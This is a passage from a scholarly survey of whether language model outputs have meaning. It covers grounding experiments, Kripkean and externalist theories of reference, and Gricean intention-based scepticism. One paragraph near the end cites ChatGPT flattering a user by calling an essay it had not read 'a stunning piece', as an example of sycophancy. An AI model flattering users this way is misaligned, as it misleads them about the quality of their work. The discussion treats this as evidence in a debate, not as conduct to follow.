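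Yet the information can be recovered with labelled examples. When the researchers trained a simple classifier on the vectors from one model's sixth layer, it distinguished warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy. But the classifier had been given the right answers for many examples, and an interpreter with only the structure would have none. A few examples may be enough. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) describes work by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick in which text-trained models generalised spatial terms such as "left" and "right", and Piantadosi and Hill take that work to show that a model needs only a few grounded examples to match its concepts to the world.

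"Near isomorphic" is therefore too strong a description for colour. Training on images appears to help. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) cites a comparison of sixteen networks in which CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, came closest to people's judgements of colour similarity.

### Smell, touch and movement

The broadest study of what models miss is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025). They asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 features, using the instructions earlier researchers had given to thousands of people. Seven features, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, were not directly about the senses or the body. Six were sensory, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five were about movements of body parts.

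For each feature, Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another, or better. GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images, so the last column below gives the results for GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had trained only on text.

| Features | All four models reached the human level in | Text-only models did so in |
|---|---|---|
| Not sensorimotor | 16 of 28 comparisons | 6 of 14 |
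| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 0 of 12 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 0 of 10 |

The decline is clear, but the text-only models also fell short on most of the non-sensory features, so the paper's title slightly overstates how well they did. The gap also varied a lot from feature to feature. In an earlier analysis, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-3.5's average ratings correlated with people's at over 0.90 for pleasantness, but only 0.38 for use of the feet and legs and 0.27 for vision.

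GPT-4 reached 0.76 for vision, and its largest improvements over GPT-3.5 were generally in features associated with vision. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on images was a major reason. This is plausible, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways that OpenAI has not published, and the pattern was much weaker for Google's models.

A newer result suggests that a model can encode much more about words than its ratings show. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words. They then compared which words were similar for the model and for people, using an evaluation set of 1,572 words. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72, and training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 in English. The extra training supplied ratings but no sensory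 input, so the model presumably already encoded much of this information but didn't reflect it well in its ratings. GPT-4o-mini can process images, so the result does not show how much text alone had contributed. But before the extra training, its ratings for vision had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, which counts somewhat against the idea that images are what a model needs to rate vision accurately.

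### Abstract words

Whether models do best with words like "justice", which nobody can see or smell, depends on how one asks, according to *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026). The researchers gave 21 models a task that people had done in an earlier experiment, which was to list four things that come to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four kinds: sensations and movements, feelings and other internal states, social matters, and verbal associations. Then they checked whether the words that drew a given kind of answer from people also drew it from the models.

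The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, while two groups of people would have correlated with each other at about 0.97. Models gave too many verbal associations and too few feelings, and larger models were not reliably better. In a separate test, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 features, such as emotion and morality, and the best one reached 0.76, against about 0.87 for people. So the models could rate how strongly a word is connected with emotion when asked, but seldom produced emotional associations otherwise.

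How much this gap in associations matters for meaning depends on which relations belong to a concept's role. If every association counts, the models' "justice" differs from ours, but a judge's also differs from a burglar's, and hardly any two people would mean the same by anything. If only the main inferences count, two speakers can mean the same thing by a word while associating different things with it, and the gap matters little. Supporters of the theory have never agreed on which relations count. Piantadosi and Hill avoid having to choose by treating meaning as a matter of degree. They note that people meant something by "water" before anyone knew that it was H₂O, and that the discovery made the concept richer.

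### Which words the account suits

Relations among words come closest to being enough for meaning in the case of logical words, as long as the sentences those words connect have some content. They also account for much of the meaning of words like "treaty" and "postage stamp", which depends mostly on what people are allowed to do with the thing and what follows from it. A model trained on text can learn a great deal of this. It can also learn a great deal of the meaning of abstract words generally, if that meaning depends more on inferences than on associations.

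Sensory words fit this account less well. For a sighted person, part of the role of "red" is that seeing a tomato can prompt it, and a text-trained model has nothing like this. But that part may not be essential to the word's meaning. People blind from birth use colour words competently and reason about colours much as sighted people do, and nobody would say their word "red" is meaningless. Unlike a text-trained model, though, they have other senses and live among people who can see.

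Names are the hardest case for this account, because it has trouble allowing for mistakes. If a name's relations to other words determined what it referred to, "Barcelona" would refer to Madrid for anyone whose only belief about Barcelona was that it is the capital of Spain. But the name still refers to Barcelona because of where the person got it, which is part of the word's history rather than its relations to other words.

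## Do a model's words refer to things because ours do?

Mistakes like the one about Barcelona were a problem for the once-standard theory that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), the philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that many people believe only one thing about Einstein, that he invented the atomic bomb, which is false. When they repeat it, they are saying something false about Einstein, though the theory implies that they are saying something true about whoever did invent the bomb. Wheeler (2025) gives another example in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*. Someone who overhears a conversation about Botticelli, and thinks Botticelli is a kind of pasta, can still correctly report that the conversation was about Botticelli.

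Kripke suggested that a name gets its reference from a chain of speakers. Parents name a baby and talk about the baby to other people, who pass the name on, perhaps for centuries. A speaker at the far end of the chain still refers to that person, whatever the speaker believes about them.

Hilary Putnam added that speakers depend on their contemporaries too. Most people can't tell an elm from a beech. If such a person points at an elm and says "That's a beech", the remark is false, so the word must refer to beeches even when this person uses it. A few experts can identify the trees, and everybody else uses the words for whatever the experts would apply them to. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour.

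Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had been talking about. Externalism is the view that what words refer to depends in this way on facts outside the user's head. If it is true, a language model's ignorance of the world may not matter much to whether its words refer to things.

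### Luke, Peano and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a picnic where ants trace a line in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, a friend named Luke texts the same sentence. Luke knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from a one-line article that wrongly credited him with the proof, which was Kurt Gödel's.

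Luke's message is a false claim about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though his only substantial belief about the man is true of somebody else. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the reference doesn't depend on his knowing that people called Peano "Peano" either, since even that could be false if both men had gone by other names in life and acquired their present ones later. The ants' line is not about anyone, because the ants, unlike Luke, don't belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

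Suppose that a language model trains on the same one-line article and outputs the same sentence. The sceptic says that the model has had access only to strings of symbols, which don't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that its inputs are "not just forms, but forms with particular histories of referential use". Luke doesn't need to know the history of the name, and neither would a model. The same answer helps with the language in which "cat" was the word for a boat. The statistics of our texts don't determine whether "cat" refers to cats or boats, but on their view the model's word refers to cats because the people who wrote the texts were talking about cats.

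Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that the argument removes an objection without proving that a model's words refer. It leaves open whether a model belongs to the community in the way Luke does. They think it appears to, since it uses language much as we do. Members may also have to draw some of the usual inferences, such as that an elm is a tree, but models are good at those.

They end with Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only link to the outside is a screen that he controls with his brainwaves. In time he learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and the one about Peano. Most people would agree that Izzy can refer to Peano, so it seems that someone isolated from the world can still refer to things in it. But Izzy is a person who wants to get out, and he has the beliefs and intentions that a sceptic thinks a model lacks. His case is therefore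 a good reply to someone who thinks reference requires sensory contact with things, but not to someone who thinks it requires intentions.

### An aardvark called Napoleon

Kripke said that to stay in the chain, a person who receives a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" from other speakers and gives it to a pet aardvark does not use it to refer to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue against Mandelkern and Linzen that a model cannot have the intention Kripke requires. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some intention may be necessary, but argue that it can only be a slight and implicit one, because otherwise small children could not refer to anything. They leave open whether models have it.

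In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that models have no mental states, at least not in our sense, and argues that their names refer even without an intention to use them as others do. *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* explains Koch's reasoning. Kripke required the intention to exclude cases in which a speaker breaks the chain, such as by naming a pet aardvark "Napoleon". People are free to do that, so something has to keep them to the old use. A model isn't free to, because its developers built it to go on using words as people used them in its training text. Its design therefore keeps it to the old use, as an intention does for us.

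An obvious objection is that models do use old names for new things. A user can tell a chatbot that Napoleon is an aardvark and ask for a bedtime story about him. In the story, "Napoleon" refers to the aardvark, if it refers to anything. Koch could say that the model has picked up a second name from the user, through a very short chain. That seems right, but it means that a model's design alone does not make a name refer to what it named in the training text, because the reference also depends on the conversation.

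Green raises two other objections in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*. The first concerns a weak version of Kripke's condition that Koch had considered, on which speakers need only have no intention to use the name differently. Green points out that if a woman told us she had not intended to refer to anyone by "Obama", we would start to doubt that she had referred to him, though she meets the weak condition. The second is that models do not use words "in just the same way" (Koch's phrase) as people, because they learn vectors from statistics and cannot look at a beach ball and call it red. Koch replies that only the practice of using the name has to continue, whatever goes on inside the user. This is a good reply, since the point of Kripke's account was that speakers need not be able to recognise what they refer to.

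Green's alternative comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Green can say "Mbwa anabweka", which is Swahili for "the dog barks", without knowing what it means. As long as he is sensitive to the first word being a noun and the second a verb, he has performed what Austin called a phatic act, and the words keep their Swahili meaning. Dust that settles in the shape of the same letters contains no words. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their outputs consist of real words with their usual meanings. His argument would apply to words like "and" and "might" as well as to names.

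Koch objects that Austin required people to utter words *as* belonging to a language, which takes an intention. A competent English speaker whose cough happens to sound like "go" has not said "go". The cough is a poor example against Green, whose test also excludes it because grammar had no part in producing it. But Koch is probably right about Austin, and Green would need a separate argument that sensitivity to grammar is enough.

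### What the designers intended

Wheeler agrees with Koch that a model's names refer, but thinks they refer because its designers built it to produce true and relevant sentences. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" intends nothing, but it displays a truth because somebody designed it to. Wheeler rejects Koch's reason because training uses people's posts as data about which words follow which. Someone who counts how often "and" occurs in philosophy books learns nothing about what Kant was claiming, and Wheeler thinks training similarly fails to connect a model to the people Kant wrote about.

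Part of Wheeler's evidence is that ChatGPT's description of itself does not match Koch's description of it. This is very weak evidence, since by its own account ChatGPT was repeating public documentation, not inspecting itself. The comparison with counting is also not quite fair, because a model ends up using the words, while a person who counts "and" ends up only with a number.

The thermostat does show that a general intention can cover cases nobody thought of. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the same idea with a thermometer and raise a difficulty. If one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are, and a second team built an identical model as a chatbot, then on this view only the second model's sentences would be meaningful, which seems odd. Wheeler could accept that result, but the training text would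 still mostly determine what the model's words refer to, as Wheeler partly concedes. A model that came into existence by accident, without training on what people wrote, would not be stating truths even if its outputs were exactly the same as a trained model's.

### Which Muhammad?

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, wrote about AI systems generally, before chatbots were well known. In their main example, a program called SmartCredit gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a score of 550, and the bank rejects her. She wants to know what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness, since she can find only arithmetic inside the program. For names, they propose that a system can denote the "dominant causal source" of the information it received under a name in training. If most of what a model absorbed under the name "Peano" came from Peano, however indirectly, then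 the name refers to Peano, even if much of the information is wrong.

This theory differs slightly from Kripke's, as Luke's case shows. Suppose whoever wrote the one-line article had read about Gödel's proof but mistakenly attributed it to Peano. The chain of uses of the word "Peano" would still lead to Peano, but the information Luke associates with the name would have come from Gödel. If the dominant source of that information determines the reference, Luke's "Peano" might refer to Gödel, and his message would then be true. For a model trained on thousands of pages about each man, the two theories will nearly always give the same referent.

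Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has only one vector for the name "Muhammad", which millions of people share. Either that vector has no dominant source, or its dominant source is a famous boxer. In the second case, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer.

The premise is true only of the vector a name has when it enters the model. The surrounding text then changes that vector, as it does with "bat", so a Muhammad in a boxing ring and a Muhammad with an overdraft end up with different vectors. This doesn't yet explain how the name refers to a particular customer, but an example of Wheeler's does. Wheeler and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account. When their bank's computer sends a message to "SAMUEL", which of them the name refers to depends on who filled in the form, even though nobody at the bank has either of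 them in mind. A chatbot that reads out a credit score likewise gets the name from a customer's record. Cappelen and Dever's principle mentions only information from training, so it would have to be extended to cover information from the conversation.

Green imagines a model whose training text mentions both Aristotle the philosopher and Aristotle Onassis, the shipping magnate. A mention of the four causes or Jackie Onassis will usually show which man the model's "Aristotle" refers to, but sometimes there will be no fact of the matter. Green does not think this is a serious problem, because people are sometimes ambiguous without knowing it.

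Hattiangadi and Schoubye's deeper objection is that everything has causes, and most effects do not represent their causes, just as a puddle does not refer to the rain. This is a fair point against any theory that relies on causes alone, so an externalist has to explain what is special about the causal chain from Peano to a model's "Peano".

### Consumers and copies

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, offers two explanations, both from existing theories of how words get their meaning. Grindrod thinks earlier discussions went wrong by first asking whether a model's internal states are about anything. Words belong to a system that existed before any particular speaker, so using a word meaningfully may take less than having a thought.

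The first explanation comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who thought that Kripke's condition, that a speaker intends to use a name as their source did, was not enough to preserve reference. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, and the name moved to the island although, as the story goes, Marco Polo meant to use it as his informants did. Evans later suggested that every name has a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the bearer. Producers can recognise the bearer and add to this information, while consumers only draw on it. Everyone who uses the name "Aristotle" today is a consumer, and they can still use it properly.

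Grindrod argues that models are consumers. They have absorbed the information associated with many names. Even older models such as BERT and GPT-2 did fairly well at tasks like identifying Barbara as a person, the UK as a place and the NHS as an organisation in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS". On this view the sceptic is partly right, because models depend on people who have encountered the things named. A system that can examine photographs may depend on them less. Evans also thought that a speaker must intend to take part in the practice of using a name, mainly to settle which of its several bearers is meant. Grindrod drops this condition because later events, such as how the conversation continues, might settle that instead.

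The second explanation comes from Ruth Millikan, who compares words to living things descended from earlier ones. People keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for both speaker and hearer. Statements, for example, survive because they often give hearers true beliefs. An utterance's meaning depends on this history, not on what the speaker had in mind. The ants' line has no such history. A model, however, outputs "Madrid" because it has picked up the patterns in where people use the word, and those patterns exist because the word was useful for talking about Madrid.

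This seems to be the best account of why the route matters, because it explains how a model differs from ants and puddles without mentioning anyone's state of mind. But a word's usefulness explains a model's use of it indirectly, through the training text, and Grindrod admits that this explanation differs from the human one. Post-training might reduce this difference, because when developers reward replies that people find helpful, usefulness to a hearer becomes a direct cause of the model's later output.

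### "I" and "here"

All these theories work best for names and words for natural kinds, such as "water". Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept Mandelkern and Linzen's claim for such words. But they ask what "democracy" or "love" could trace back to, if not ideas in people's heads. They also ask what "here" refers to in the output of a system that has no particular location, and who "us" and "them" are.

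Speakers hand down a rule that "I" refers to whoever is speaking. The word's past uses don't settle what it refers to on a given occasion, since it has referred to somebody different nearly every time. A model can inherit the rule along with the word, but the rule picks out a referent only if there is a speaker. When a chatbot outputs "I recommend the earlier train", the candidates for the speaker include the model, the company that runs it, and the character that the model has learned to play. Baggio and Murphy suggest that if anything in a chatbot counts as a member of our linguistic community, it may be the character. Grindrod concedes that words like "I" need more work. Most theories of such words that don't appeal to the speaker's intentions rely on pointing, tone of voice or what both people can see, and a text-only model has little or no access to any of these.

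This is a real limit, but it doesn't affect sentences that contain no such word, including "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and most sentences in an encyclopaedia.

Baggio and Murphy object more generally that only people refer to things, by using words, and that the words themselves never do. They think that even Luke's message is about Peano only because of how our minds interpret it. If they are right, externalism is wrong about people as well as models, so models pose no special problem for it.

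### Libraries and photocopiers

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written and have no thoughts of their own. Lederman and Mahowald call their version of this idea bibliotechnism. They distinguish basic meaning, which words have when someone with beliefs and intentions produces them, from derivative meaning, which copies inherit. For example, if a page about Shakespeare blows into a broken photocopier and the machine copies it by accident, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who group this view with Jessica Pepp's in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025), also accept that photocopies are meaningful.

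Models, however, write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald approach the problem through simpler programs:

- **A program that copies words at random.** Each "Shakespeare" it copies refers to the poet. But if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing, because only luck put the words together.
- **A program that takes a person's sentence and swaps the names.** It might turn the same sentence into "Plato was born in 1564". This is new and false, but it is meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

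A new sentence can inherit meaning if its words are copies and something reliable governs how they are combined. Lederman and Mahowald propose intelligibility, meaning that somebody could understand the string by the conventions of English. Grammar is not enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but unintelligible. A model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, but would produce gibberish if it were trained on gibberish. They conclude that models are causally sensitive to the intelligibility of their training text, and so their new sentences have derivative meaning.

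Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with English*, their imaginary language that matches English in everything but meaning. Since a model trained on English* would plausibly produce the same outputs as one trained on English, they argue that models are sensitive only to statistical patterns that usually go with intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself.

This objection is strong against accounts that derive reference from a model's internal structure, but much weaker against accounts based on history. A photocopier responds only to ink, so it would produce the same page whether the original was in English or English*, yet its copies inherit the original's meaning in both cases. Likewise, in the Twin Earth case, people with the same beliefs referred to different liquids. An externalist should say that our model's outputs are in English and the other model's are in English*.

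Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still point out that a photocopier leaves the text as it was, whereas a model breaks it up and builds something new. Baggio and Murphy similarly point out that tokens can be fragments without the history of use that words have. GPT-4's tokeniser, for example, splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". But the specks of ink that make up a printed word have no such history either. It matters only that the output consists of whole, well-formed words and sentences, as it nearly always does with current models.

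Externalists have to accept the strange result that two identical models can differ in whether their words refer to anything. Baggio and Murphy imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell out English sentences. It could be as fluent as any other model, and could even have the same weights, but its words would refer to nothing because no one had ever used them. If identical models can differ in this way, then reference does not explain anything a model can do. It only determines how we should read a model's sentences and when we should call them false.

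### Names that a model makes up

Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism has trouble explaining names that a model invents, because a copy needs an original. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for the person and describe their life. It produced "Marion Starlight", who had a critical role in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died after the fall of its leaders. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no one in the training text had used it for him. In a second example, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of the picture and uses the names to describe it, so even the things named did not exist until the model produced them.

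If these names refer, their reference has to come from somewhere. Lederman and Mahowald consider four human sources:

| Source of the intention | Their objection |
|---|---|
| People who give feedback in post-training | Models without such feedback can probably do the task too |
| The designers | Identical models can have different purposes |
| The user who writes the prompt | A random process might have produced the same prompt |
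| The reader | Readers can also learn from things that have no linguistic meaning |

They think the reader is the most promising of the four. Cappelen and Dever hold that we should interpret a system in whatever way gives the interpreter the most knowledge. But suppose a species of frog evolved to make a croak that sounded like "rain", and made it only on nights before rain. We could learn about the weather from the croak, but it would not be an English word.

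Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the simplest explanation is that the model itself has intentions, in a sense that requires neither consciousness nor intelligence. They also have some sympathy for the alternative of keeping bibliotechnism and denying that the invented names refer.

The Robespierre case is weaker than it looks because the description also fits Saint-Just fairly well. He sat on the same committee and died on the same day. If the name refers to Robespierre in particular, something other than the description must have singled him out, and we would have to look inside the model to find it.

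The picture is a better example, but we may be able to explain it without a new intention. English has conventions for introducing names as well as for using them. After "call the left-hand tower Bob", the name "Bob" refers to the left-hand tower. A model can inherit this convention as it inherits the word "tower", and the old words then determine what the new one refers to. Similarly, when a model writes software and names a new function, the rules of the programming language make the name refer to that function, whatever the model intended.

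On Kripke's account, convention alone does not make a name refer, because whoever introduces the name must intend it to refer to a particular thing. But if conventions are enough for the words of a programming language to refer, it is not obvious why English words should need an intention as well.

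## Must a speaker intend something for its words to have meaning?

Many philosophers think that a speaker must intend something for its English words to have meaning, and most of them build on Grice's account of speaker meaning in *Meaning* (1957). Grice wanted to know how telling people something differs from merely getting them to believe it. He proposed a condition, looked for a case that met it but in which no one was told anything, and then added another condition to exclude that case.

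### Grice's three intentions

Suppose a man leaves his neighbour's handkerchief at the scene of a murder, hoping that the detective will suspect the neighbour. He intends to produce a belief, but he hasn't told the detective anything, and his plan depends on the detective not noticing his intention. Grice therefore held that to mean something, a speaker must also intend the audience to recognise what the speaker is trying to do.

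Herod meets that condition when he presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish. He intends her to believe that John is dead, and no doubt intends her to see that he intends this. But he has shown her this rather than told her. She can see the head, so she would believe that John is dead whatever she thought Herod intended.

Grice found the missing condition by comparing a photograph with a drawing. A photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X would make Mr X suspicious even if he found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene would make him suspicious only if he thought somebody was trying to inform him, since otherwise it might be a doodle.

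*Grice on Meaning* sets out the finished account as three intentions. To mean that Madrid is the capital of Spain, a speaker must intend

1. that the audience believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain,
2. that the audience recognise this intention, and
3. that the audience come to believe it by recognising this intention.

Requests follow the same pattern, except that the intended effect is an action. A policeman who stops a car by waving means something by the wave, but one who stops it by standing in the road doesn't mean anything by standing there. Grice added that recognising the intention must give the audience a reason to respond, not just cause the response. For example, a grunt intended to make somebody blush would mean nothing, even if they blushed uncontrollably on recognising that intention.

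Grice denied that speakers usually go through this thinking consciously. We assume that people intend what their words normally convey unless we have a good reason to think otherwise. If the words could convey two things, we use the situation to work out which one the speaker intends. For example, we assume that someone who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump.

Grice also hoped to derive the lasting, conventional meaning of a sentence from what speakers mean by it on particular occasions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*. As a "first shot", he suggested that a sentence means whatever people in general intend to get across by it.

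On that suggestion, a chatbot without intentions could not mean anything *by* "Madrid is the capital of Spain", but the intentions of English speakers would still have given the sentence a meaning. Grice also wrote that, roughly, a particular utterance means something only if somebody meant something by it. But he saw a difficulty with traffic lights. A change to red means that the traffic is to stop, though it would be odd to say that the city council meant this by the change. To conclude that chatbot outputs are meaningless, a sceptic needs to claim that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if there is an intention behind them on that occasion, which is a stronger claim than Grice's general project supplies.

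### Bats, glasses and boots

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the stronger claim in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, where it is the first premise of their argument. They support it with examples about a speaker called Sita. Their second premise is that language models lack the necessary intentions.

Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." In fact it is a baseball bat. Everyone else can see this, so they take her to be talking about the baseball bat, and on that reading her sentence is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, it seems that "bat" meant the animal because Sita intended it to, even though her listeners reasonably took it to mean the baseball bat.

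Pronouns raise the same issue. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," most readers will suppose that Maya was wearing her own glasses. But if Sita needs her glasses to recognise people at a distance, the second sentence is more likely to be about Sita. Either woman could also be wearing the other's glasses, which makes four readings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only the speaker's intention could determine which reading is correct, so if a model without intentions output these words, none of the four would be the correct one.

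Whether "Malik is quite tall" is true depends on whom he is being compared with. Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall, which is tall for a boy of his age but short for a human being. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the speaker's intention determines which comparison applies.

"Meaningless" seems too strong for what these examples could establish, since a meaningless string has no readings. If nothing settles who "she" is, the sentence about the glasses still has four possible readings, and on all of them somebody was wearing red glasses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also allow an exception for "tall" when a model takes the comparison from the user's prompt, and chatbots nearly always reply to a prompt. For example, if a parent asks whether Malik is tall for his age, the question supplies the comparison.

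Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore add a more general argument. Words are sounds or marks that could have meant anything. Conventions give them their meanings, but conventions differ between communities. "Boot" means a kind of footwear in Canada, and in Britain it can also mean the luggage space of a car. When Sita says "There is something in the boot", her intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. Any string could belong to countless possible languages, so they conclude that a string has no meaning on a particular occasion unless a speaker's intentions connect it to one of those languages.

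The argument shows that something must connect a string to a language, but not that only an intention can. An intention may be needed to choose between two meanings that "boot" already has, but that doesn't show that "boot" would have no meaning without the intention. A string's origin might also connect it to a language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this for photocopies, though they would say that the original writer's intentions still connect the copy to the language. But then whatever produces a string need not have intentions of its own, and the dispute about chatbots is partly over how much of the original meaning survives training.

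### How meaningless text could be useful

Anyone who calls chatbot outputs meaningless has to explain how people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's explanation is that we, in effect, pretend that a competent speaker wrote them. Sita would do the same with an ant's trail that happened to look like the sentence about the bat. She would automatically read it as English, even if she knew that an ant had made it, and would take it to be about whichever kind of bat came to mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what she reads into the trail "ersatz meaning", a form of attributed meaning. *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* connects this idea with a 1982 essay by Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels, in which waves appear to leave lines of Wordsworth on a beach.

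Pretending that a chatbot's words have meaning can be useful. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot outputs that a bat is a mammal that can fly. On this view, there is no fact about which kind of bat the word means. But a reader who thinks of the animal gets a relevant, true answer, whereas the sentence is obviously false if read as being about baseball bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves rely on ChatGPT for their figure for the average height of a five-year-old boy, 102 to 109 cm.

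But the benefit to the reader cannot be the whole explanation. When a chatbot outputs that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, we would benefit most from taking "Barcelona" to mean Madrid, yet we call the output false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can explain this because, on their view, we pretend that the output comes from a competent English speaker, who would not use "Barcelona" to mean Madrid. They must also explain why this pretence leads to the truth so much more often with chatbots than with ants. Presumably, many of the people who wrote the training text were trying to say true things, which makes the output a sign of how things are, as smoke is a sign of fire.

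Complaints about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, presuppose that the outputs have meaning, as do complaints about hallucination. Stone and Stojnić point out that ChatGPT called an essay by Guinzburg that it had not read "a stunning piece", and we can't tell that this is flattery unless we know what it means. They fear that if we say the reader supplies such meaning, we will end up concluding that the audience supplies all meaning, even that of human speech.

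These complaints show that people treat the outputs as meaningful, but the sceptic's theory predicts that too. Someone who reads fortunes in tea leaves may complain that the leaves were wrong about a wedding, but that doesn't show the leaves had a meaning of their own. To answer the sceptic, Stone and Stojnić also need an account of how the outputs could have meaning without intentions.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

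Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as a conflict between three claims, each of which has some appeal:

1. What chatbots output is meaningful.
2. Their outputs can be meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim, as do Bender and the other critics who introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots". Cappelen and Dever reject the third in a book they wrote after *Making AI Intelligible*, where they describe ChatGPT as a full linguistic and cognitive agent that knows, believes and wants things. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever never explain what it would be for ChatGPT to have a communicative intention.

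Stone and Stojnić themselves give up the second claim. So does Green, who points out that words can have linguistic meaning without speaker meaning. On this view, Bender and her co-authors were wrong to infer an absence of meaning from an absence of communicative intent.

Wheeler also rejects the second claim, but appeals to the designers' intentions instead. Stone and Stojnić think this works for older programs, such as one that turns the results of a weather simulation into a written forecast. Engineers designed each step of such a program so that its sentences would faithfully report the data. Nobody did this for ChatGPT. When it output "those pieces", apparently about Guinzburg's essays, no designer had decided that it might need to refer to them or that this phrase would be the right one to use.

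### Saying what one did not mean

The case for giving up the second claim starts from the fact that people often say things they did not mean. In an example from Stone and Stojnić, a doctor wants a nurse to give Mary her medication at six o'clock. He believes Mary is in Room 9, and his watch shows four, so he points at Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But the watch stopped an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse gives the medication to Jane at seven, and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. His words were about Jane and seven o'clock, even though he meant that Mary should have it at six.

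The same doctor texts the nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", a message he meant for his child. The nurse carries out a medical test at four. Stone and Stojnić say it would be bizarre to tell the nurse that the message only seemed to have a meaning.

Their simplest case is a slip of the tongue. A quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by accident. The contestant never intended to use the word "rats", yet the sentence is false, and the contestant loses the point even if everybody realises it was a slip.

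Psychologists' models of speech explain how this can happen. A speaker has a mental lexicon, a network of stored words linked to their meanings, grammar and sounds. When the speaker wants to talk about a dog, the concept activates the word "dog", and some of the activation spreads to related words such as "cat" and "bone". The speaker normally says the most active word, which is occasionally the wrong one. Stone and Stojnić conclude that the word a person utters depends on which entry in the lexicon was selected, whatever the person intended. The entry belongs to a particular English word because of its history. For example, "racket" meaning sports equipment goes back through French to Arabic, while "racket" meaning noise began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound.

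This account leads to the same conclusion as Hattiangadi and Schoubye's about Sita and the window. Her belief that she was looking at an animal activated the entry for the animal, so she uttered that word, and her sentence was false. The example therefore does not favour intentions over mechanisms.

Stone and Stojnić argue that language models select words in a broadly similar way. Early in training, a model's vectors for different occurrences of "racket" differ only at random. Occurrences near "tennis" and "serve" help the model predict other words about sport, and occurrences near "din" and "banging" help it predict words about noise, so training moves the two groups of vectors apart. They cite evidence that trained models encode fairly fine distinctions between word senses and use them to produce text. A model also gets its words from people, through the training text. On their account,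 this is enough for the model's "racket" to be one of the two English words, with its usual meaning. Likewise, a chess program makes real chess moves because its designers built it to act in accordance with the rules, even if it does not intend to follow them.

This still leaves pronouns. Stone and Stojnić believe that grammatical rules settle those too, as this sentence suggests:

*Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her.*

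People find the sentence odd. They hear "her" as a mistaken way of referring to Reagan, although Thatcher is the only woman mentioned and the sentence would make sense if "her" meant Thatcher. They still hear it that way even if the speaker explains that "her" was supposed to be Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić infer that when a speaker draws a parallel between two clauses, a rule of English connects the pronoun to whatever has the same position in the first clause. If the speaker's intentions determined whom "her" refers to, listeners would choose the sensible reading.

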